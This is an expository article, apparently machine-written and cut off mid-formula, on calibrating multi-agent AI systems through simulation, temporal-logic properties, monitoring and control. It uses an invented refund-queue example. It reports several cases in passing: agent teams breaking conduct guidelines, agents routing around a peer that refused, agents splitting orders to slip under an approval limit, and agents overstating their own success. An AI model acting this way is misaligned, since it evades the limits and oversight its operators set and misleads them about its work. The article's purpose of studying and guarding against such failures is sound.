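# Calibrating deployed multi-agent systems through simulation, run-time verification and control

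## What it means to calibrate a multi-agent system

An agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. Examples include a chess engine, a self-driving car, a trading program and a customer-service bot that can pay refunds. Several agents form a multi-agent system when the actions of one affect the others, and the system includes the channels, tools and rules they share. Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages, for example by writing to the same file or adding to the same queue.

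Multi-agent systems show emergent behaviour, which means system-wide patterns that arise from interaction and that testing one agent alone cannot reveal. An operator cannot adjust these patterns directly but can change settings, such as a threshold, a prompt, a model version, the number of agents or a rate limit. Calibrating a multi-agent system means building a simulation that matches it, choosing settings that keep the real system within stated bounds, and continuing to do both for as long as the system is in use.

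Many newer agents run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text and can only produce text on its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the ordinary software that turns such a model into an agent. A "harness" passes the model its instructions, converts its output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. A "scaffold" adds tools and memory. The agent works by repeatedly planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. For a refund claim, the model might read the customer's message and output a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to produce the next step. Because the model samples its output at random, the same claim can lead to different actions on different days.

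### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

A multi-agent system can fail even if its operator has tested each agent thoroughly. An earlier report from the same group at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, states that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), describes six ways in which agents under a single owner can fail together, with an invented case for each.

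Errors cascade from one agent to the next. If a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K, the purchasing, production and shipping agents all build on the wrong figure. Agents also misunderstand each other's messages. For example, a grid-control agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail, and a communications agent announces that the power is back. Agents that share a model tend to fail on the same inputs, so five fraud checks built on one model may all miss the same fraud. Conformity in discussion is a separate problem. If the first message in a planning session pushes a weak idea, the replies tend to agree with it, and each agreement adds to the pressure on the next agent.

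The remaining two concern agents' assumptions and objectives. For example, a stock agent orders games consoles for a coming craze, assuming that prices will hold, while a pricing agent raises the price by 250% and eliminates the demand. Agents with conflicting objectives can also work against each other indefinitely. When a cash-saving agent imposes an approval limit on orders, an agent that aims to keep shelves full splits its orders into lots of $9,999, just below the limit.

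The evidence for the six is uneven, but there are good numbers on shared errors. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The report also cites Cemri and colleagues, who traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents.

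*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model working alone with a team of agents running the same model. It used 12 tasks in which profit conflicts with good conduct, ten of them based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's published guidelines for the model's behaviour less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model working alone scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every case in which it had refused the job. The transcripts show one way this happens. When an agent declined to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. A test of that agent alone would have recorded a correct refusal. Newer models have replaced the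 ones in the study, and the researchers picked tasks that would bring out the conflict, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems, though the mechanism seems more likely to.

### The refund example

In most of these cases, somebody reading the logs could find the message or decision that went wrong, but sometimes there isn't one. An invented retailer, for example, runs 200 language-model agents that each handle 6 refund claims an hour, or 1,200 in total. The agents settle most claims and escalate 4% of them, 48 an hour, to 10 human reviewers. Each reviewer decides 12 cases an hour, so together they can decide 120, two and a half times the ordinary load. If a case has had no answer for 20 minutes, the agent submits it again, which is a sensible precaution against lost messages. Together the reviewers clear two cases a minute, so the wait reaches 20 minutes when 40 cases are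 queued. The retailer owns all the agents and can change any of their settings.

Suppose a batch of faulty goods pushes the escalation rate to 12%. The reviewers receive 144 cases an hour and decide 120, so the queue grows by only 24 an hour and reaches 40 after 100 minutes. New cases now wait longer than 20 minutes, and the first copies arrive 20 minutes later. If the reviewers can't recognise copies and must decide each one as a separate case, arrivals double to 288 an hour and the queue grows by 168 an hour. The queue takes about 31 minutes to grow from 40 to 80, compared with 100 minutes to reach the first 40.

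The system may stay overloaded even after the surge ends. If the agents resubmit a case after every 20 minutes of waiting, they submit it three times once it has waited more than 40 minutes. The ordinary 48 cases an hour then become 144 submissions an hour, the same load as during the surge.

| Situation | New cases an hour | Times each goes in | Arrivals an hour | Change in queue an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
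| Ordinary day | 48 | 1 | 48 | stays short |
| Surge, wait under 20 minutes | 144 | 1 | 144 | +24 |
| Surge, wait of 20 to 40 minutes | 144 | 2 | 288 | +168 |
| After the surge, wait of 20 to 40 minutes | 48 | 2 | 96 | −24 |
| After the surge, wait of 40 to 60 minutes | 48 | 3 | 144 | +24 |

The system has a tipping point at about 80 queued cases. A backlog smaller than that clears by itself once the faulty goods are dealt with, but a larger one keeps growing even on a normal day. Every agent followed its rules about which claims to escalate and when to follow up.

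Engineers who run large computer services call this pattern a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes the system into a bad state that then sustains itself. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients give up after 9 seconds and retry up to three times. A 200-second burst of 20 requests a second fills the queue, which is still full 600 seconds after the burst ends. The server normally runs at 95% of capacity, so one retry per request is enough to swamp it. The refund reviewers run at 40%, so they can absorb one extra copy of every case, but not two.

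The same thing happens on the machines that serve language models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, sent a model server calls at 0.6 times its capacity, with a burst of under two minutes at 2.7 times capacity. Each call allowed up to four attempts, enough to raise the normal load to 2.4 times capacity. With retries on and no countermeasure, the server delivered none of the calls that arrived in the twelve minutes after the burst, whereas with retries off, service recovered within nine minutes.

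A case with human reviewers comes from San Francisco, where a power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point that afternoon or evening. Requests rose well above normal from about 5 pm, some cars waited at junctions for an answer, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some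 robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no software failure in the cars themselves and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo's own explanation concerns a setting, the confirmation checks it had introduced early on out of caution. The checks had worked in smaller outages, and the company was now refining them "to match our current scale". Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions cars repeating their requests, so the backlog resembles the first 100 minutes of the refund surge more than the runaway that follows.

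### Fitting, tuning and calibrated forecasts

"Calibration" means different things in different fields. Traffic engineers use the word for adjusting a model, whereas financial regulators use it for adjusting the real system. The US Federal Highway Administration defines calibration as selecting the parameters with which a traffic simulation best reproduces measurements from the road. The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA issues final guidelines regarding circuit breakers under MiFID II* (2017) announces European guidelines on the "calibration" of circuit breakers, the mechanisms that halt trading or reject extreme prices on a live exchange. *Large Population Models* (2025), on simulations of whole populations, uses "calibration" in the traffic engineers' sense and explains it as "tuning" the simulation's parameters.

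Fitting means adjusting a simulation until its output matches records of the real system, as the retailer does when it takes the 4% escalation rate and the 12 decisions an hour from its records and puts them into a simulation. Tuning means adjusting the real system's settings until its behaviour stays within stated bounds, as the retailer does when it changes the resubmission timer from 20 minutes to 60. With the longer timer, no agent would resubmit anything until the queue reached 120 cases, which would take five hours during the surge at 24 cases an hour.

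A simulation can fit the records well and still lead to bad tuning. On ordinary days the refund queue almost never gets near 40 cases, so a simulation that leaves out the resubmission rule will match the records about as well as one that includes it. The retailer could fit the wrong model almost perfectly and conclude that a surge would only lengthen the queue slowly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that a flexible model can often match a dataset even when its structure is wrong, which is why checking the model requires data that was not used to fit it.

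In statistics, calibration is also a property of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. More generally, $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c)=c$, where $c$ is the stated probability and $Y=1$ means the event happens. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two sides of this equation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a forecast can be calibrated and still be useless. If 4% of claims need a human and a refund agent gives every claim a 4% chance of needing one, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help identify the 48 claims to escalate.

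Language-model agents often fail even this modest test. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate, after the work was over, how likely it was that they had solved each of 100 programming tasks. The GPT agent's estimates averaged 73% against a true success rate of 35%, Gemini's 77% against 22%, and Claude's 61% against 27%. Overconfidence matters for tuning wherever an agent escalates cases based on its own confidence, because it will send too few to a human. But good forecasts would not have helped the refund reviewers, since the 12% may all have been claims that needed a person.

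### Simulation, run-time verification and control

An operator calibrates by going round a cycle of simulation, run-time verification and control.

Simulation is the only one of these methods that can show what would happen under conditions the system has not met. The retailer can simulate a 12% day repeatedly, with the timer at 20 minutes and at 60, and find the tipping point at 80 cases without making customers wait. Operators can also test remedies before a real surge, which matters because even obvious ones can fail. One obvious remedy for a retry storm is to cancel the server's work on calls that have already timed out. Zhang and Wang tried this on a test server with artificial load, and cancellation alone did not restore service in any run with retries on. Attaching each retry to the work already in progress did restore it, but not in combination with immediate cancellation, which removed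 the work before the retry could attach.

However, a simulation contains only what its builders put into it, and the retailer cannot learn from it that today is a 12% day. That requires run-time verification, in which a monitor reads the trace (the time-ordered record of events in the running system) and checks it against stated properties such as "no case waits more than 20 minutes". A monitor can catch problems that the simulation left out if the trace records them. Zhang and Wang found that their server's built-in counter missed a third to half of the input text the server had processed, because it counted an input only after the first piece of the answer appeared, and much of the wasted work ended before that point.

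Control changes what the system does while it runs, by blocking an action, adjusting a setting or pausing the agents. Without it, a monitor can only report that the queue has passed 40. Control needs a monitor's readings to act on, and without a simulation the operator has to guess how large a change to make. Since the outage, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which is a form of monitoring. It has also added a form of control, a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of these requests. Waymo could fit a simulation to a record like the trace from 20 December and use it to estimate how many remote workers a city-wide blackout would require with twice as many cars on the road.

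## Stating the wanted behaviour so that it can be checked

Simulation, monitoring and control all depend on a statement of the wanted behaviour that is precise enough to test. Such a statement is called a property, and a trace, or a set of traces, either satisfies it or violates it. "Refunds should be quick, and somebody should check the big ones" is not a property until the retailer decides which refunds are big, who checks them, whether the check must come before the payment, and how often the system may fall short. Making these decisions takes most of the effort, and the retailer can then write the property in formal notation.

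### What a property can be about

Some properties concern a single action. For example, one payment record is enough to check that a refund doesn't exceed the price of the item. Others concern one agent's history, so checking that an agent looks up the order before paying also requires a record of its earlier steps. Some properties concern several agents jointly, such as a cap on what all 200 agents together pay one customer. The agents can exceed this cap even if no agent's own log shows a violation. A property can also limit how often something happens over many runs, and one run isn't enough to check it.

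Joint properties are often the ones that developers and users care about, as Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues note in *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems*, but research on language-model agents has made little progress on them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, only one of which was based on probabilistic methods, and lists emergent interaction between agents as an open problem.

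### The notation

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how facts that are true or false at each step change along a trace. It uses the ordinary signs $\neg$ (not), $\lor$ (or) and $\rightarrow$ (if-then), and adds operators for time:

- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{paid twice}$ (always): the system never pays a claim twice.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\text{answered}$ (eventually): the customer gets an answer at some point.
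- $\text{locked}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{verified}$ (until): the account stays locked until the customer proves who they are.

The formula $\mathbf{F}\,\text{answered}$ says that a customer eventually gets an answer. No log of a running system can show that it has failed, because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. Metric temporal logic deals with this by attaching time bounds to the operators. With time in minutes, $\mathbf{G}(\text{escalated}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\,\text{decided})$ means that every escalated case gets a decision within 20 minutes, and the log shows a failure as soon as 20 minutes pass without one.

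Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to measured quantities and gives a number as well as a verdict. If $q(t)$ is the length of the queue at time $t$, the property $\mathbf{G}(q\le 40)$ has the margin

$$\rho=\min_t\,\bigl(40-q(t)\bigr).$$

With a queue limit of 40, a shift in which the queue peaks at 31 passes with a margin of 9, and one in which it peaks at 65 fails with a margin of −25. The margin is useful for tuning because it can show that a new setting has improved things even if the shift still fails. A yes-or-no verdict would be the same for a peak of 41 as for a peak of 400. Bortolussi and colleagues describe a similar measure, the distance from satisfying a property, and point to work on finding the parameters that bring a model closest to satisfying it.

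A probabilistic bound sets a minimum or maximum for the chance that a run satisfies a formula. For example, $\Pr(\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\,\text{decided})\ge 0.95$ means that a case has at least a 95% chance of being decided within 20 minutes.

Many requirements concern only the current value of one measured quantity, with no conditions on order or timing. For these, a plain threshold such as $q\le 40$ is enough, and more people can read it.

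### Three requirements for the refund example

**R1: no refund above \$500 before a reviewer approves it.** Everything paid on one claim counts as one refund, since otherwise an agent could pay \$900 as two lots of \$450. Let $p_c$ mean that a payment takes claim $c$ over the limit, and $a_c$ that a reviewer approves the claim. Then, for every claim $c$,

$$(\neg p_c\ \mathbf{U}\ a_c)\ \lor\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg p_c.$$

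In LTL, "until" requires that the approval eventually comes, so with only the part before the "or", every large claim that the reviewers rightly refuse would be a violation. The part after the "or" allows those refusals.

**R2: refunds to one customer, summed over all agents, stay within \$1,000 a day.** A day here runs from midnight to midnight. (A rolling 24 hours would be stricter, because the calendar version allows \$1,000 at 11:50 pm and another \$1,000 twenty minutes later.) If $r_{i,k}$ is what agent $i$ has paid customer $k$ since midnight, then, for every customer $k$,

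$$\mathbf{G}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{200} r_{i,k}\le 1000\Bigr).$$

Limiting each agent to \$1,000 per customer does not guarantee R2. Suppose a customer makes three claims of \$400 and they go to three different agents. Each agent pays \$400, which is within its own limit and too little to need a reviewer, so the customer receives \$1,200. With 200 agents, the individual limits would allow \$200,000 a day. To guarantee R2 through individual limits alone, the retailer would have to set each one at \$5.

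**R3: the queue exceeds 40 cases in at most 1% of eight-hour shifts.** With time in hours,

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}\;q>40\bigr)\le 0.01.$$

A retailer that works three shifts a day has 1,095 shifts a year, so R3 allows about eleven bad ones. One bad shift doesn't violate R3, and it takes many runs to establish a rate as low as 1%.

In practice only R1 needs temporal logic. R2 becomes a plain threshold once the retailer keeps a running total for each customer, and R3 is a threshold plus a count of shifts.

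### How swarm engineers do it

Engineers of robot swarms already write requirements for emergent behaviour. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that the existing ISO standards for service and industrial robots cover individual machines, not swarms. In their method, they start by identifying hazards, then find a measurable quantity that would reveal each one and set limits on it for normal operation, particular faults and the worst case.

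They apply it to a cloakroom where robots store and fetch jackets. Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary (unmoved for more than 10 seconds) outside the delivery site at any time. If half the robots have faults in half their wheel motors, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10% or more. Together, the robots must come within 2 metres of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds of faultless operation, or fewer than 20 times with faults. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team tested all but one of them in a 3D simulator.

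In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues wrote some of these as formulas. They expressed a ban on robots in front of the fire exit using the probability that a robot enters that zone within $T$ time steps. This formula has the same form as R3.

The 10% limit is a proportion, which Bortolussi and colleagues recommend for systems that agents can join and leave. In the refund queue, 40 cases mean a 20-minute wait when all 10 reviewers are at work, but a 40-minute wait when only five are. A limit of four cases per reviewer would keep the wait at 20 minutes in both situations. In small groups, however, one agent can change a proportion a lot. The cloakroom trials used five robots, so a single stationary robot was already 20% of the swarm.

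### What to log, and how much slack to allow

To check R1, the retailer must log the amount of each payment, the claim it belongs to, the approval and the reviewer who gave it, and must know whether the approval came before the payment. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that a system of many agents may have no single meaningful order of events. Their monitor instead records which earlier events could have influenced each action. For R1, the retailer would link each payment to the approval it relied on, which is safer than comparing timestamps from two machines. The record of the approval should also come from the reviewers' own system, because an agent can claim an approval it never received.

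Checking R2 requires a record of every payment by every agent and a way to recognise one customer behind two accounts. The order of the payments doesn't matter, since only their total is checked. For R3 the retailer should log each arrival and each decision, because an hourly reading of the queue could miss a peak. Resubmitted copies count, because the reviewers have to work through them too.

Logs have gaps, and the wording of a rule determines what happens when a record is missing. In the cloakroom trials with physical robots, the tracking cameras could lose track of a robot while it was under a carrier. Positions were available for only 79% to 90% of the time, and the longest gap was 22.8 seconds, during which nobody could tell whether the robot had stood still for ten seconds. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), who describe *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on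 an agent's actions, prefer rules of the form "pay only if approved", which block the payment when the record is missing, whereas a rule such as "do not pay if flagged" would let it through.

Most limits on measured quantities also need a tolerance band, a zone where the property still holds but somebody should act. The outer edge should be where the harm begins. The inner edge should leave time to respond but be far enough from ordinary values that normal variation and measurement error don't set off constant alarms. In the cloakroom, no robot may enter the red zone at the fire exit, and at most one may be in the 50-centimetre amber margin around it. In the refund surge, an alert at 30 cases would come 25 minutes before the queue reached 40, the length at which resubmissions begin, and nearly an hour before the tipping point. R1 needs no band, because an unapproved payment has either happened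 or not.

### Errors in translating a written policy

Many companies will start from a written policy, which may itself be unclear. *PolicyBank* (2026) cites audits that found reference answers contradicting the written policy in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the benchmark's successor, an airline's agents must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, but a "yes" could be read as covering a whole batch of announced changes or only the next one. Yu and colleagues checked 353 such actions by a language-model agent against the airline's rules. They found that 66.3% broke the rules if a "yes" covers only the next change, and 36.8% if it covers the whole batch.

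Language models often translate requirements into formulas that are well-formed but wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. It wrote valid LTL for 89.3% of them but captured the meaning of only 43.8%. The model picked out nearly all the basic facts but combined them wrongly, for instance by reading "unless" as a simple "and not" where the engineers meant "until". Accuracy rose to 88.4% when the model only broke each requirement into a tree, and fixed rules then assembled the formula. The researchers left out requirements with explicit deadlines, such as "within 20 minutes", which plain LTL can't express.

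Later models do better without such help. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, collected 450 formulas from six models, whose first-attempt success ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. But the average was 17% on one requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted", which doesn't restrict what happens when one of them does hold. The same mistake is easy to make with R1. If it is written as "if a reviewer has approved the refund, the agent may pay it", an unapproved payment doesn't violate it.

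Translating whole policies into rules introduces further errors. Yu and colleagues had a model with 26 billion parameters turn airline and retail policies into candidate rules, and 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not work as written. One rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. In a telecoms policy, "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue, which would have refused 47 of 49 requests in successful runs. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a better result. A model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules in one go, and they gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The two results are not directly comparable, because this score is for a finished rule set and the defect rates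 are for raw candidates.

One way to catch mistakes is to translate the formula back into English, formalise that English again and have a solver compare the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) found in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* that rules which failed this comparison had drifted further from the original text than rules which passed. But agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right. If the first formula omits a clause, the English made from it will too, and the formulas will match. Replaying old logs, as Yu and colleagues did to find the inverted telecoms rule, catches rules that block legitimate work. Testing the formula on a few invented traces as well takes little extra work. For R1, an unapproved payment of \$600 should fail, while a refused claim for \$600 and an unapproved payment of \$400 should both pass.

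### Harms that nobody specified

Agents that refused every claim and escalated none would satisfy R1, R2 and R3. The retailer can add a requirement to pay valid claims, but it can't list harms that nobody has thought of. Palumbo and colleagues state that enforcement cannot make up for a condition missing from the policy. This problem is especially serious for multi-agent systems, where the interactions that cause trouble are often unforeseen.

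Limits on outcomes can catch some harms that nobody specified. For example, a spiral of resubmissions violates R3, even though R3 doesn't mention resubmissions. Anomaly detection goes further, since it flags departures from the usual pattern and needs no definition of harm. It might detect a sudden doubling in submissions per case, but it will also flag harmless changes and miss a harm that has been part of the pattern since the first day. People can report problems that no monitor covers. A reviewer may notice the same case returning, but a customer whom an agent wrongly refused may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

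Open-ended audits have the best quantitative evidence of the responses here. Yu and colleagues gave a second language model the full airline and retail policies and a sample of 160 actions. It flagged 14 actions that their rule-based checker had passed, under clauses the checker didn't include. The model was also unreliable. When it judged the same sample on only the clauses the checker did include, it disagreed with the checker 77 times, and the transcripts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of those cases. Still, the disagreements exposed two retail clauses that the checker had implemented badly. After the researchers added rules for them, the measured violation rate among retail actions that had got past their safeguards rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

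## Building a simulation and fitting it to the real system

The retailer needs to know whether the queue will stay within R3 before a batch of faulty goods causes a surge in refunds. It has to test a surge in a simulation of the refund operation, and the results are only useful if the simulation behaves like the real operation. The builder has to decide what to reproduce, then adjust the unknown quantities until the simulation's output matches the records.

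### The four parts to reproduce

A simulation needs an environment, the agents, the infrastructure they share and the safeguards around them. In the refund example, the environment is the customers, including how many claims they send each hour, what they write, and how often a faulty batch produces hundreds of similar claims. The agents are the 200 programs that settle or escalate those claims. The shared infrastructure includes the review queue with its 10 reviewers, the order database, the payment service and the server that runs the language model, any of which can be slow or fail. The safeguards are the approval rule, the daily cap, the alerts and the resubmission timer.

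Safeguards are easy to leave out of a simulation because most do nothing under normal conditions, but without the resubmission timer, the simulated queue has no tipping point.

The property determines how much detail each part needs. R3 concerns the length of the queue, so a simulated claim can be little more than an arrival time and a label. R1 forbids large payments without approval. A persuasive message from a customer might lead an agent to break this rule, so a test of R1 needs the full text of the conversation.

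### Deployed agents or cheaper stand-ins

The 200 agents handle 9,600 claims in an eight-hour shift. If each claim takes ten calls to the language model, one simulated shift takes 96,000 calls and 1,000 shifts take 96 million. A stand-in that escalates each claim with 4% probability makes no calls, so an ordinary computer can use it to simulate thousands of shifts in minutes.

The stand-ins take little compute to run because they leave out nearly everything the agents might do. If they escalate independently of each other, the hourly number of escalations averages 48 with a standard deviation of about 7. The reviewers' capacity of 120 is more than ten standard deviations above that average, so surges that exceed it would almost never happen in the simulation. The real agents share a model and may all start escalating cases about the same faulty kettle on the same morning. A builder can write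 that surge into the stand-ins only if they anticipate it.

Many simulations mix the two. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) had seven real language models compete for ten simulated users. Each user chose a model according to current preferences, then raised or lowered that model's standing depending on whether it answered a factual question correctly. Even with such simple users, market shares departed from benchmark scores. In one run with six of the models, Qwen3 took 51.6% of the questions, although a share in proportion to its score would have been 33.3%. The real models supplied realistic errors, and the simulated users needed so little computation that it was practical to run 200 rounds of competition.

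The retailer could do something similar by running its deployed agents on a few thousand recorded claims, including some from past faulty batches. It can use the results to estimate how often the agents escalate each type of claim and how strongly their decisions are correlated, then set the stand-ins to match. It should then simulate a few shifts with the deployed agents and again with the stand-ins, because a large difference in the queue would mean that the stand-ins fail to reproduce some important behavior.

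### Running the same code in both places

A stand-in is a second version of the agent that someone has to keep consistent with the first. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running identical agent code inside and outside a simulator. The agents are belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which developers write by hand and which keep explicit records of their beliefs, goals and current plans. Each agent repeats a loop of sensing, deliberating and acting. The discrete-event simulator jumps from one event to the next instead of advancing the clock in fixed steps.

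For this to work, the agents must read the time, draw random numbers, perceive, act and exchange messages through an interface that the simulator can take over. Suppose the retailer simulates an eight-hour shift in eight minutes. If the agents read the computer's own clock, their 20-minute timer never runs out, and the runaway queue never appears in the simulation. Randomness is harder to control with language models, since a hosted model may offer no way to repeat a random sample. The operator can record the model's replies and play them back, but only while the agent keeps sending the same text.

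Baiardi and colleagues tested their method on 17 simulated drones, a leader flying in a circle and 16 followers that had to keep an even ring around it. They summed the squared distances between the followers and their ideal positions, and repeated each experiment 100 times with different random seeds. They also varied how finely the simulator divided up the agents' work. In the coarsest version, all the agents completed a full loop of work together. In the middle version, they completed their loops one at a time. In the finest, the steps of different agents could interleave, so an agent might act on an outdated reading.

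When the agents ran one loop a second on a regular schedule, the followers kept their ring formation in the two coarser versions of the simulation but lost it in the finest, where they needed two loops a second. A developer who had used only the coarser versions would have approved a program that fails once the drones run independently.

Baiardi and colleagues then ran the same code on a desktop computer, with each agent as a separate thread, and the error again failed to settle towards zero. This only roughly confirms the fine-grained simulation, because the desktop agents looped as fast as the processor allowed instead of once or twice a second, and the drones' movements were still simulated. The study is therefore stronger evidence that coarse timing can hide a fault than that fine timing predicts a real flight.

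A fault in the refund agents could stay hidden in the same way. Suppose a customer has received \$600 today and has two more claims of \$400 each, which go to different agents. Both agents check the running total at the same moment, see \$600, and pay, so the customer ends up with \$1,400, which violates R2. In a simulation where each agent finishes checking and paying before the next one starts, this can never happen.

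### Testing the isolation

A simulation that runs the deployed agents also runs their tools, and a refund agent's tools move money. The builder replaces the payment service with an imitation, but a single wrong setting can connect an agent to the real one. An agent that has been told everything is simulated might then keep paying refunds and dismiss any evidence that the money is real. The operator therefore can't rely on the agents to notice that they are using the real service.

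Before every run, the retailer can test whether the simulation is isolated from real systems. A small program runs in the same environment as the agents, with the same permissions, and tries to reach an outside website, the real payment service and the system that emails customers. The run goes ahead only if every attempt fails. The simulated agents should also hold test credentials that the real payment service rejects, so that a network mistake alone cannot lead to a real payment. If the real service also raised an alert whenever it received those credentials, the retailer could detect a leak that opened after the run had started.

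### A market of language-model agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's open-source market simulator of the same name, in which language models fill every role. Some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Each agent is a separate program that connects to a central server. The server accepts only requests to register an agent, list the available actions or carry one out. The actions are searching, sending a message, proposing an order, paying and collecting incoming messages. Agents look up the list of actions while they run, so researchers can add an action such as a refund without rewriting the agents.

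The customers and businesses are synthetic. Each customer wants one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The generator then creates businesses around those wishes, only some of which meet all of them. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase gives the customer a utility of

$$U = V\times F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price, $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every wish and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost \$20 on average, the right meal at \$18 is worth \$22 to the customer and the wrong one loses \$18. Since the researchers know every wish and every price, they can calculate the best possible total and see how far short the agents fall.

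Bansal and colleagues tested models available in 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several small open models. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. With an ordinary text search, going from three results to 100 cut total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. The researchers describe this as a decline with scale, but they varied the number of search results, not the number of agents in the market.

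The order in which offers arrived had a larger effect. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and the third almost never. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, at 60% against 13.3%, or 4.5-fold. Yet GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results. A test that showed an agent three offers side by side could easily have missed the bias toward first offers. In a whole market, that bias would reward businesses for speed over price or quality.

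Newer models have replaced all of these, so the effect sizes may be out of date. The researchers also invented the menus, prices and customers. Their market can reveal a weakness in the agents, but it can't predict how much business a slow restaurant would lose in a real city. To predict that, the builder has to fit the simulation to records.

### Fitting by trial and comparison

The retailer already knows some quantities, such as the length of the timer and the number of reviewers, and can count others. It estimates the rest by fitting the simulation to its records. For example, if the log doesn't record when a reviewer opens a case, the retailer may not know how fast the reviewers work. It first gives each unknown parameter a prior, a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before any comparison with the records. It also chooses summary statistics, a few numbers that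 stand for a whole log, because two random runs never match event by event. It then simulates with many parameter values, compares the summaries with the real ones, and keeps the values whose summaries come close or gives them more weight.

Approximate Bayesian computation follows this recipe almost literally. Suppose the retailer knows that 48 cases an hour arrive and that the average case gets its decision 5 minutes after escalation, and it wants to estimate how many cases a reviewer decides in an hour:

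1. Draw a value at random from the prior, here any speed from 8 to 20 decisions an hour.
2. Simulate a shift with reviewers of that speed.
3. Calculate the average time from escalation to decision.
4. Keep the value if the result is within half a minute of the recorded 5 minutes, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat 10,000 times.

About 2,000 values are accepted, most of them between 11 and 13 decisions an hour. They approximate the posterior, the distribution of plausible values given the records. A smaller tolerance gives a more precise estimate, but only up to a point. One shift has only 384 cases, so its average time varies by about a quarter of a minute by chance, and a much stricter test would reject good values because of that variation. Instead of using a hard cut-off, the retailer can weight each value by how closely its simulation matches the records. It can also work in rounds,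 drawing later values near those that did well earlier and adjusting the weights to correct for the uneven drawing.

Computing time grows quickly with the number of parameters. If the records narrow each of four parameters to a tenth of its range, only about one draw in 10,000 is kept. If each simulator run takes 30 seconds, each kept draw requires about three and a half days of computing.

### Ruling out values with an emulator

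History matching reduces the cost by discarding bad regions first. It relies on an emulator, a fast statistical substitute for the simulator, which learns from a modest number of runs and then predicts the output at settings nobody has simulated. A common choice is a Gaussian process. Its prediction for a setting $\theta$ is

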